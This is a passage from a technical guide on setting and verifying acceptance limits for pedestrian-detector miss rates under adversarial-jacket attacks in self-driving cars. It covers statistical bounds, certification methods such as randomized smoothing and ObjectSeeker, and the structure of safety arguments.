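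If a developer underestimates a, the car can miss pedestrians far more often than the tolerated rate. Suppose the developer assumes one attack in 10,000 encounters and accepts an m_A of 0.60. If attacks rise to one in 100, the car misses pedestrians in 0.6% of all encounters, sixty times the tolerated rate. Limiting the average also doesn't protect individuals. Someone who wants to injure a particular person could give that person the jacket, and the share of attacked encounters for the victim would be close to one.

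The objection is weaker for people who wear such a pattern because they like it. Sales figures and street surveys can show how common it is, although fashion can change quickly too. A developer could not justify excluding all attacks by arguing that the attacker is to blame. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the car cannot prevent, but buying a jacket is not misconduct, and a more robust detector could prevent some of the collisions that attacks cause.

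The formula is still useful if the developer sets a limit on a instead of forecasting it. The limit is the highest share of attacked encounters at which the car may stay in service. The developer derives m_A from this limit and monitors the fleet for signs that the share is rising. Werling and colleagues already include field monitoring, and suspend automated driving on some stretches of road when conditions differ from their model. However, monitoring can reveal a new attack only after the first encounters with it, so the limit has to be well above the share observed today.

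### Other criteria, tried on one detector

Other acceptance criteria either leave out *a* or use it differently. A camera-only car might miss the pedestrian in 0.004% of ordinary encounters and 5% of attacked ones.

**A limit conditional on attack** applies directly to m_A. If the limit is 0.01, the car fails, however rare attacks are. A tester can check the result without anyone having to predict the attacker's behaviour. Justifying 0.01 is difficult, because the developer can do so only by deriving it from the tolerated harm and an assumed maximum for a.

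**A limit on relative degradation** leads to the opposite result. The car confirms 99.996% of pedestrians without an attack and 95% with one. This is a relative loss of 5%, so the car passes a limit of 10%, even though it misses 1,250 times as many pedestrians under attack. Relative degradation is a poor safety criterion because it hides large increases in rare failures.

**Parity with a human driver** depends on what the developer averages over. Suppose a driver misses the pedestrian in 0.0001 of encounters, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. With one attack in 1,000 encounters, the car misses 0.00009 overall and does slightly better than the driver. In attacked encounters it does 500 times worse. Werling and colleagues use the overall comparison, called a positive risk balance, and require

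k · λ_system < λ_human

for each level of injury, with a safety factor k above 1. With k = 1.2, the car in this example would fail.

A developer can also compare the new version of the car with the previous one. If the previous version missed the pedestrian in 8% of attacked encounters and the new one misses fewer, the new one has improved, but both may be unacceptable. The comparison is fair only if the tester designs a new attack for each version.

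**Reduction as far as reasonably practicable** requires the developer to adopt every safety measure whose cost is not out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose retraining would cut m_A from 0.05 to 0.02 but raise m₀ from 0.00004 to 0.00005. Retraining would then reduce total misses only if more than about one encounter in 3,000 is attacked, so this criterion also depends on a. It sets no upper limit on risk, so a detector may satisfy it and still be too dangerous to use. Safety engineers therefore combine it with a fixed limit. The car has to meet the limit, and the developer has to keep reducing the risk below it while the cost is reasonable.

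**Estimated damage** also takes into account whether anyone notices the attack. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define the probability of damage as the probability that an attack succeeds and goes undetected. For each test image i, they find the smallest change dᵢ that fools the model. If ψ(d) is the probability that nobody notices a change of size d, their estimate over n images is

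P = (1/n) × Σ ψ(dᵢ)

Images that resist every attack add nothing to the sum. Suppose attacks on three of four images need changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to succeed, the probabilities that nobody notices these changes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the fourth image resists every attack. The estimate is then (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1)/4 = 0.40.

This method avoids choosing a single attack budget, which matters because the ranking of classifiers can depend on the budget. The experiment tested four image classifiers with attacks on 200 small photographs. At a budget of 2/255, the attacks succeeded on 16% of images for one classifier and 20% for another, but at 8/255 they succeeded on 48% for the first and 42% for the second. The estimated probabilities of damage for these two were nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.43. A third classifier had the lowest values on all three measures, at 13%, 33% and 0.33.

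These scores cannot serve as an acceptance value. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no people to judge whether a change was noticeable, so they used the average resistance of the four classifiers instead. The scores are therefore only relative, and adding a fifth classifier would change them all.

The method also assumes that larger changes are more likely to be noticed and stopped. This makes sense for a website where a person reviews uploaded pictures, but a passer-by who notices a strange jacket at a crossing cannot stop the car. Noticing the attack reduces the damage only if the car itself recognises the pattern and slows down. If it did so in 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the car in the example would miss the pedestrian in 2% of attacked encounters instead of 5%.

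| Criterion | Illustrative limit | The car's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total misses, a = 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | pass |
| Total misses, a = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00054 | fail |
| Misses per attacked encounter | 0.01 | 0.05 | fail |
| Relative degradation | 10% | 5% | pass |
| Parity with a driver, overall, a = 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | pass |
| Parity with a driver, attacked encounters only | 0.0001 | 0.05 | fail |
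| Previous version under attack | 0.08 | 0.05 | pass |

A developer who is allowed to choose the criterion after the test can therefore obtain either a pass or a fail. The main acceptance value should be a limit on misses per attacked encounter, derived from the tolerated rate and a cautious upper limit on *a*. Developers should also have to meet a separate limit on ordinary misses, so that protection against attacks does not endanger everyone else, and to reduce risk further where practicable.

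### Failure rates for safety-critical systems

A limit could also come from the failure rate that engineers require of safety-critical equipment. A 2023 survey tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. For situations where someone could die, it used a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second, or one failure in about 32 years of continuous operation. Under attack, the digit classifier made roughly 0.1 errors per second of computing time and the photograph classifier roughly 100. These rates exceeded the limit by factors of about a hundred million and a hundred billion, and no defence came close to meeting the limit. Even without an attack, the error rate was around 10⁻⁴ per second.

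The finding is a strong reason not to treat a classifier as a safety-critical component by itself, but errors per second are the wrong measure for a pedestrian detector. As the survey acknowledges, a faster computer processes more images and so makes more errors per second with the same model. The error rate under attack also assumes that every image is attacked, and it counts each wrong image as a dangerous failure, although a tracker can ignore an isolated miss. At 30 images a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ errors per second would allow only one error in 30 billion images.

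The vehicle-electronics standard ISO 26262 does not support applying such a rate to a neural network either. It quantifies the risk from random hardware failures, but for software it prescribes development methods that become stricter as the risk rises. Werling and colleagues add that engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically.

Very low rates are appropriate for injuries. In an example with invented accident figures, Werling and colleagues calculate that human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per second, which is even lower than the survey's limit. A developer should apply rates of this size to the harm the car causes and then work out how many misses the detector may contribute.

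### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the design cannot handle a situation. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests setting a quantitative limit on the vehicle's risk and breaking that limit down into requirements that engineers can test on each component. Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, does not explain how either, because it starts from a limit that the developer has already broken down. Nolte, Salem and colleagues likewise find in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a traceable link between the vehicle's safety and the performance of its AI components, but gives no specific method for making one.

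Published accounts disagree about whether ISO 21448 covers attacks. Borg and colleagues, describing the standard while it was in development, write that it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks. Klemenc and Trittenbach, citing the 2022 edition, write that it explicitly requires an assessment of the risk from adversarial attacks. They say the same of ISO/PAS 8800, then unpublished. A developer should therefore cite the exact clause and edition of each standard in the test plan. The disagreement makes little difference to the evaluation, because the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 brings a feasible jacket attack into scope anyway.

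None of these accounts mentions a required miss rate under attack. Klemenc and Trittenbach concluded in 2023 that neither regulation nor research gave enough technical guidance on assessing the risk. Standards and approval rules change, so the developer should check those in force in each country where the detector will be sold and record what they require. If any of them sets a limit, the developer may choose a stricter value but not a looser one.

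### Separate limits for children, night and distance

A detector can meet an overall limit and still protect one group badly. Suppose children make up 5% of attacked encounters, and the detector fails to detect 6% of the children but only 0.3% of the adults. The average miss rate is 0.585%, which meets a limit of 0.6%, although the detector misses children twenty times as often as adults. Children are harder to detect partly because they are small. A child 1.10 metres tall at 50 metres is about as many pixels tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 80 metres.

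The fairest rule is to apply the same tolerated rate to every group. The limit under attack then varies, because a group that the car already misses more often without an attack leaves less room for attacked misses. With r = 0.0001 and a = 0.01, invented clean miss rates give these limits:

| Group | Ordinary encounters missed (m₀) | Highest acceptable m_A |
|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 0.00004 | 0.0060 |
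| Children by day | 0.00006 | 0.0041 |
| Adults at night | 0.00008 | 0.0021 |
| Children at night | 0.00012 | none |

The last group exceeds the tolerated rate without any attack, so the developer would have to improve the car or stop it from driving itself at night.

Distance must be treated differently because the car passes through many distances in every encounter. At the crossing, the car has to confirm the pedestrian between 50 metres, where detection is first required, and 25 metres, where the car must start braking. The tester should count the encounters in which the car fails to do this. A detection at 10 metres comes too late to prevent a collision at 60 km/h, so it must not improve the result. The tester also needs a separate range for each speed and road surface.

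### Choosing and recording the value

The developer completes these steps before anyone runs an attack on the test images:

1. **State the tolerated harm.** Give the highest acceptable rate of injuries for each level of severity, and explain whether it comes from human accident figures, an earlier system or a regulation.
2. **Convert it to a miss rate.** Estimate how often the car has to stop for a pedestrian and how often a miss leads to a collision and an injury. Use the cautious end of each estimate.
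3. **Measure ordinary misses.** Use images and drives that are not in the test set. If a group already exceeds its tolerated rate, stop and change the car.
4. **Set the ceiling on attacked encounters.** Write down how the fleet will detect a rise in attacks and who can withdraw the car from service.
5. **Calculate m_A for each group.** Cover at least adults and children, by day and at night.
6. **Translate it into a limit for the detector.** Use closed-loop runs with real sequences of misses to find how many encounters the detector may lose within the required distances. Claim help from another sensor only if the attack leaves that sensor unaffected.
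7. **Add limits on side effects.** Fix the highest clean miss rate and the highest rate of false alarms at the confidence threshold the car will use.
8. **Freeze the record.** Mark each number as measured, calculated or assumed, give its source, and have someone outside the development team sign and date the document.

The record for the camera-only car could read as follows, with the illustrative figures from above:

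At speeds up to 60 km/h by day, the detector may fail to confirm, between 50 and 25 metres away, an adult wearing an adversarial jacket in at most 6 of 1,000 encounters. The limit is 4 of 1,000 for children by day and 2 of 1,000 for adults at night. The car does not drive itself at night where children are likely to cross. These limits assume that at most 1 in 100 encounters involves an attack, and they lapse if monitoring shows a higher share.

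The record should also state how the tester will allow for the limited number of encounters, because a detector that misses 6 times in 1,000 encounters may have a true miss rate above or below 0.6%.

If the detector fails, the developer may change the car and derive a new limit, but may not raise the existing limit to fit the result. For example, reducing the top speed from 60 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance at the crossing from 50 metres to about 28, assuming the same braking rate and 1.5 seconds to react. A pedestrian at 28 metres appears 1.8 times as tall in the camera image as one at 50 metres. The new limit needs a new record and a test on images that the team has not yet used.

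## Showing that the acceptance value is met

Suppose the acceptance value is a miss rate of 6% in attacked encounters, as in the earlier example where one encounter in 1,000 involves an attack. A tester runs 300 attacked encounters, each with a different pedestrian, and the detector misses 10 of the pedestrians. The measured miss rate is 3.3%, but another 300 pedestrians might have produced 6 misses or 15. The developer has to show that the true miss rate, among everyone the car could meet, is no higher than 6%. The tester therefore compares the acceptance value with an upper confidence bound, which is calculated to fall below the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

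### The exact binomial bound

If each pedestrian is an independent trial and the true miss rate is p, the chance of at most k misses in n trials is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i pedestrians the detector misses. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. At any higher rate, so few misses would be even less likely. A spreadsheet gives the bound as BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k).

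| Misses in 300 | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Limit of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | pass |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.59% | pass |
| 11 | 3.7% | 5.996% | pass |
| 12 | 4.0% | 6.40% | fail |

When there are no misses, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation gives a quick estimate of the minimum size for any test. The limits in the last section's example record were 6, 4 and 2 misses per 1,000 encounters for adults by day, children by day and adults at night. Even a detector that never misses needs 498, 748 and 1,497 encounters to show that it meets them.

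The tester would need at least 26 misses in 300 to show with the same confidence that the true miss rate is above 6%. A result of 12 to 25 misses is unclear, and it counts as a fail because the developer has to prove that the acceptance value is met.

A small test therefore rejects many good detectors. With 300 pedestrians, a detector with a true miss rate of 4% passes 46% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 81% of the time. With 1,000 pedestrians, a detector can miss up to 47 and still pass, and the 4% detector has about an 88% chance of passing. At the stricter limit of 6 misses per 1,000, a detector that misses 3 per 1,000 needs about 3,200 encounters for an 80% chance of passing. The developer should calculate the chance of passing before paying for the test.

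### Frames, subgroups and repeated tests

The formula assumes independent trials, but frames of the same person are not independent. Suppose a tester films 30 people, takes 10 frames of each and counts 10 misses in the 300 frames. The formula again gives an upper bound of 5.6%. But all 10 misses may come from one person, and the upper bound for one failure among 30 people is 14.9%.

The effective sample size shows how many independent trials the frames are worth:

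n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the number of frames, m the number of frames per person, and ρ the correlation between frames of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same outcome). The tester can estimate it as ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p), where p is the overall miss rate and c is the chance that the detector misses a person in a second frame after missing them in one. If c is 81% and p is 3.3%, ρ is 0.80 and the 300 frames give about as much information as 37 independent trials. A miss rate of 3.3% then has an upper bound of about 13%.

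The simplest remedy is to count each encounter once, which is also how the acceptance value is defined. The formula is still useful when encounters share something, such as a volunteer or a crossing. If ten volunteers each make 30 approaches and ρ is 0.3, the 300 encounters provide only as much information as about 31 independent ones.

The tester has to plan the number of pedestrians in each subgroup separately. If 30 of the 300 pedestrians are children and the detector finds them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for children is still 9.5%. The test would need at least 49 children to show a rate below 6%.

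Testing many groups may require a correction, depending on the decision. If the detector must pass in every group, no correction is needed, because a group whose true rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This requirement makes it harder for the developer to succeed, since a detector with a 90% chance of passing in each of eight groups passes in all eight only 43% of the time. The risk to pedestrians grows if the developer tests 20 groups and lets the car drive itself wherever a group passes. If all 20 are just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Naming the groups in advance and dividing the 5% among them limits this risk. With 20 groups, each gets 0.25%, and the rule for zero misses changes from 3/n to 6/n.

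A developer can also spoil the test data by learning from it. If the team sees which pedestrians the detector missed and retrains it until it finds them, the next score on those images is poor evidence of how well it detects other pedestrians. Even without such retraining, repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten detectors each have a true rate of 6% and take separate tests of 300 pedestrians, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The test set should therefore stay sealed, and the developer should submit one frozen version and use new pedestrians after a fail. A developer who wants up to five attempts on the same set can agree on that limit beforehand and use an error of 1% for each attempt, provided that the team learns only that a version failed.

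Finally, a tester might choose attacks after seeing the results. If the tester tries five jacket patterns and then drops the two strongest as unrealistic, the bound describes patterns that an attacker would have no reason to prefer. Reporting only the strongest pattern is cautious but slightly exaggerates its effect, since it may have suited these 300 people by luck. The earlier protocol avoids both errors by selecting the pattern on separate images. If attacks are chosen afresh for each pedestrian, the tester fixes the list of attacks in advance and records a miss if any of them succeeds. Each person still gives one yes-or-no outcome, so the binomial bound remains valid.

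### Attacks that nobody tried

All of these remedies address sampling error, so they bound the miss rate only under the attacks the tester used. With 300,000 independent pedestrians and the same 3.3% of misses, the upper bound would fall to 3.4%, but a better attack might still hide 20% of the pedestrians. Testing with a stronger attack can reveal this weakness, and a certificate can rule it out.

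A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output. The tester checks each pedestrian in the test set, counts everyone without a certificate as a miss, and uses the binomial formula to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. If 285 of 300 pedestrians have certificates, the developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that no attack within the budget hides more than 7.6% of pedestrians. This covers both kinds of uncertainty, but certificates for detectors are still far from covering 95% of pedestrians.

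### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the output for one image with the typical output for many noisy copies of it. A small adversarial change shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the typical output cannot change much. For an image classifier, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

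where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester estimates p₁, a lower bound on the share of copies that receive the most common class, and p₂, an upper bound on the share that receive the runner-up. If σ is 0.25, p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, r is 0.58, and no change with an L2 norm below 0.58 can alter the class.

A detector returns a list of boxes of varying length, so there is no single class to vote on. Averaging the boxes doesn't work well either, because a few wild outputs can drag an average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used medians instead:

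1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add random noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. Remove most of the noise with a separate network and run the detector on every copy.
3. Sort the boxes by class and by position in a 3-by-3 grid, so that boxes around the same object line up across copies.
4. Take the median of each box edge and of the class label as the output.
5. Calculate how far an attack could move each median.
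6. Check the worst box that these limits allow against the true box.

The fifth step uses the percentiles of the noisy outputs. If an attack has an L2 norm of at most ε, the attacked median lies between the percentiles

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

of the outputs for the clean image. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of them, the method moves further out, to roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the sorted values.

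The last step can be shown with a true box of 40 by 100 pixels and an identical predicted box. If an attack can move each edge by up to 5 pixels, the worst result is a box of 30 by 90 pixels. Its IoU is 0.675, which is above the usual limit of 0.5, so the pedestrian has a certificate. If each edge can move by up to 10 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.40 and the pedestrian has no certificate. The certificate also requires the label to be the same at both percentiles.

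The results were weak. On everyday photographs, YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.7% without smoothing and 32.0% with it. Its certified AP, the minimum guaranteed under any attack within the budget, was 4.2%. Two other detectors had higher clean scores, but their certified APs were only 1.7% and 1.5%.

The budget is also small. An L2 norm of 0.36 is less than the 0.44 of the invisible pixel change in the earlier linear example and about one fiftieth of the norm of the 20-by-20-pixel patch, so the certificate does not apply to jackets.

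Smoothing also has its own sampling error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of noisy copies and the risks of wrongly claiming or denying robustness. Chiang and colleagues set the confidence for each limit at 99.999%. A box has ten limits, two for each edge and two for the label, so the chance that at least one of 300 certificates is false is at most 3%. A tester who combines these certificates with a binomial bound has to add that 3% to the bound's 5% chance of error.

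At 30 frames a second, testing 2,000 copies of each frame requires 60,000 detector runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification almost ten times faster for image classifiers. Even with the same speedup for detectors, a car would still need about 6,000 runs a second. *COMMIT* (2024) extended median smoothing to systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. It certifies both that an object's score stays above the detection threshold and that its box stays accurate, which is closer to what a car needs. However, it still requires repeated runs on noisy inputs.

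### Masking out the patch

Patch certificates rely on the patch's limited area, because its pixels can change by any amount.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, paired an ordinary detector with a second network that judges whether each part of the image contains an object. Each feature in the second network depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. If a patch is p pixels wide, each feature covers r pixels and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

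⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch and features 8 pixels apart, that is 8 of the 48 across the image. The network also clips negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can erase the evidence in those features but cannot make them count against an object. If enough evidence remains elsewhere and the detector has drawn no box there, the system raises an alarm.

The guarantee is that the system either finds part of the object or raises an alarm. On KITTI, with YOLOv4 as the detector and a patch covering 0.6% of the image, the guarantee held for 30.6% of objects when the patch was far away, but for only 2.1% when the patch was on the object. The system raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images, which is about one false alarm every two seconds at 30 frames a second.

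*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time, which gives 120 masked images. If a line does not cross the patch, blanking the patch's side removes the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds on the other side. For example, a pedestrian with a patch on the chest may still be recognisable from the legs.

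The method then has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit that step. It deletes a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker could try to create a false box that triggers the deletion without touching the pedestrian. The proof rules this out when

(0.6 · |b| − |b outside g|) / |g| > T

Here b is the box from the masked image, g is the true box, |·| is an area in pixels, and T is the share of the pedestrian that the final box must cover. Suppose the detector finds only the legs, in a box of 2,000 pixels that lies entirely inside a true box of 4,000 pixels. The left side is 1,200/4,000 = 0.30, so some reported box will always cover at least 30% of the pedestrian. If 1,300 of the 2,000 pixels lay outside the true box, the left side would be negative and the proof would fail.

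To certify a pedestrian, the tester checks, for every position the patch could take, that some mask covers the patch and leaves a box meeting this condition. If any position has no such mask, the pedestrian is not certified. The proof holds even against attackers who know the whole defence.

With a patch covering 1% of the image, the certified recall on KITTI was 82.3% for patches far from the object, 48.9% for patches close to it and 10.3% for patches on it. DetectorGuard reached 24.2%, 8.3% and 0.7% in the same test. Clean AP was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% for the unprotected detector.

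These figures cover cars and cyclists as well as pedestrians, and large objects are easier to certify. They also use T = 0, so any overlap counts, even from a box that covers the whole image, and 82.3% can therefore exceed the clean recall of 80%, which requires an IoU of 0.5. On the other hand, the patch is very large for a distant pedestrian. In an image from the crossing camera, 1% of the area is a square 111 pixels wide, which would completely cover a person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A developer should certify against a patch sized to the person.

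The proof also assumes a single patch, so it does not cover a scene with two people in patterned jackets. Xiang and colleagues tested two smaller patches by combining masks in pairs, which turned 40 basic masks into 1,600 ordered pairs. On 200 everyday photographs, certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%.

Even the version for a single patch needs 121 detector runs per image. Using only ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 images a second. That is close to the camera's 30, but few cars would have eight processors available for one detector.

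More recent patch certificates are mostly for classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) builds a set of masks guaranteed to cover the patch, with computation that grows only linearly, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees an alarm for harmful patches even on some images that the classifier already gets wrong. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch. These advances may eventually help detectors, but ObjectSeeker's results still appear to be the best available for patches in driving scenes.

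### Carrying intervals through a network

Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on noisy or masked copies of the image. Interval bound propagation, one such method, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it. For example, if a neuron computes twice one pixel minus another, and the pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3, its normal output is 0.7. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the network's output. If the lower end of the range for the pedestrian score is above the confidence threshold, no attack within the pixel limit can push the score below the threshold.

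Interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a later step subtracts its value from itself, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

A detector's boxes need the same treatment. *VerifIoU* (2024) carries the ranges of the box edges through the IoU formula and proposes two ways of bounding the result. The choice of method matters. For the box whose edges can each move by 5 pixels, dividing the smallest possible overlap (2,700 pixels) by the largest possible union (5,500) gives a lower bound of 0.49, just too low for a certificate. But no single box has both values, and checking the boxes that can actually occur gives a lower bound of 0.675.

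*LipSSD* reviews the work on certification and reports that it covers single-object detectors and a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. The crossing camera's images have 75 times as many pixels. *LipSSD* also concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and datasets.

DeepCert, a 2021 method for image classifiers, describes a disturbance by one number, such as the density of haze, instead of a separate range for each pixel. It also covers blur and contrast, and it uses both testing and formal verification. The method suits claims about weather, like the fog limit for the stop-sign detector, but not claims about attacks, because an attacker's pattern has far too many degrees of freedom to describe with one number.

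The table compares the guarantees. The figures for smoothing and masking apply only if the car uses the same procedure on every frame, because the proof does not cover the plain detector.

| Method | Guarantee | Budget | Certified result | Detector runs per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 | L2 change of up to 0.36 | AP of 4.2% on everyday photographs | 2,000 |
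| DetectorGuard | A box touching the object, or an alarm | One patch, 1% of the image | KITTI recall of 0.7% for a patch on the object, 24.2% far away | 1, plus a second network |
| ObjectSeeker | Right class and a box touching the object | One patch, 1% of the image | KITTI recall of 10.3% for a patch on the object, 82.3% far away | 121 |
| Interval bounds | Score or IoU stays above a limit | Small change to every pixel | Not yet practical for large detectors | 1 |

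### Reading the gap between attack and certificate

Attacks give a lower bound on how many pedestrians the worst attack within the budget can hide, and certificates give an upper bound. Suppose the strongest attack tested hides 10 of 300 pedestrians and 240 have certificates. The worst attack then hides at least 10 (3.3%) and at most 60 (20%). The remaining 50 are undecided because no attack has hidden them and they have no certificate.

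With a limit of 6%, the detector passes if at most 11 of the 300 pedestrians lack a certificate, and fails if the attacks hide at least 26. Neither happens in the example. The developer can say that the detector met the limit under the attacks tried, but not that it would meet the limit under every attack in the budget.

A large gap between the performance measured under attack and the certified performance can come from a weak attack or a loose bound. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector and reduced its recall by only 1.1%, although the certified AP was far below the clean AP. They concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. A weak attack may also explain part of the gap, because theirs took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image, while the detector used 2,000.

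ObjectSeeker's proof is also loose because it covers attackers who can set every pixel in the patch to any value, including values that no printer and camera could reproduce. The detector may therefore still find an object without a certificate, whatever pattern is printed on a real jacket.

The two figures must also describe the same thing. Zheng and colleagues used a single T-SEA patch to attack detectors protected by DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, and AP for people was between 68% and 72%. Subtracting ObjectSeeker's 10.3% from those results would be meaningless, because the images, the patch and the measure all differ. Even on the same images, the miss rate under attack could be higher than the certified ceiling if the miss rate is based on an IoU of 0.5 and the certificate accepts any overlap.

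The earlier protocol's extra attacks, run only on surviving pedestrians, narrow the gap from one side. Finer masks or a budget closer to the real jacket may narrow it from the other side by certifying more people. The developer may reduce the budget only if the scope statement justifies it, and must do so before seeing which pedestrians the change would certify.

The acceptance value concerns encounters, whereas these certificates cover single frames. If the tracker confirms a pedestrian after four detections in five frames, four certified frames in one such window guarantee confirmation, provided that the boxes are accurate enough for the tracker to link them. If the car is still far enough away to stop, the tester can count the encounter as certified and apply the binomial bound to the remaining encounters. Certifying a quarter of all frames could cover many encounters if those frames come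 in runs, or none if they are scattered.

For the jacket in the model scope statement, neither method currently gives a final answer. The pattern covers most of the upper body, so a mask that removes it leaves only the head or the legs. Even for a much simpler patch, the best certified recall is about one object in ten. The developer therefore has to test with strong attacks and state the result as a bound for those attacks only. If the acceptance decision requires protection against every attack in the budget, the developer has to get that protection from a sensor the jacket does not affect.

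## Building the safety argument

In the example test, the detector missed 10 of 300 pedestrians in adversarial jackets, and the upper bound of 5.6% was within the 6% limit. That result supports releasing the car only if the tester used a strong attack, suitable pedestrians and the same software as the car. The safety argument has to establish all of these conditions. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) finds that automated driving still lacks a conclusive and widely accepted safety argument, so developers have no agreed model to follow.

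### From a measured claim to a useful one

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate claims about something measured from claims about something useful. They illustrate the difference with American bombers of the Second World War. The planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The engines needed the armour even though they had fewer holes, because planes hit there tended not to return.

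At the crossing, the measured claim is that the detector missed 10 of 300 people. The useful claim, at the top of the argument, could read:

*By day, at up to 30 miles per hour, the detector fails to confirm at most 6% of adults who approach the crossing in a jacket with the strongest pattern in the test log, while they are between 50 and 25 metres away.*

The speed comes from the scope statement. The example acceptance record allowed 60 km/h (37 miles per hour), but an argument can cover only the conditions that all its evidence shares. Five sub-claims connect the measurement to the top claim.

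| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The scope is right | Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, signed scope statement, separate analyses of posters, light and tampering | An equally easy clothing attack outside the budget, such as matching trousers |
| The limit is justified | Signed acceptance record, closed-loop runs, ceiling of one attacked encounter in 1,000 | Fleet data showing more frequent attacks |
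| The attacks were strong enough | Attack log, fault checks, adaptive attacks on every defence, a second team's repeat | A known method within the budget that hides more people |
| The data are representative | Counts of encounters by crossing type, weather, clothing and movement, audit of the labels | A common kind of pedestrian or crossing that the test left out |
| The tested model is the deployed one | Checksums, identical settings, saved images run again on the car's computer | Different boxes on the car's computer |

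The third sub-claim covers only known methods, so that a reviewer can check it.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the sub-claims together to guarantee the claim above them. If the sub-claims only support it, one is missing. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that this method has no standard way to find the missing sub-claim. They borrow a checklist from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "materials", a reviewer would ask whether the tester printed the pattern on the kind of cloth people wear in the rain.

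The claim about data is easy to get wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public set of crossing videos against their own requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and showed no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They also showed no fog, no one running, and no one with an umbrella or waterproof jacket. A jacket test with the same gaps would provide little evidence of how a detector performs on a wet morning in a British town.

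The claim about the deployed model can fail even when nobody retrains it. Paterson and colleagues describe a car whose computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, and they repeat the verification on that hardware. When testing against attacks, the tester should also design patterns on both the original and the lower-precision model, because rounding can disrupt the gradient and make the lower-precision model look more robust than it is.

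### Where the fragment fits in AMLAS

AMLAS, the method behind the stop-sign limits described earlier, provides argument patterns for six stages of development: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A pattern is a tree of claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. Further down, the tree divides those requirements into performance and robustness.

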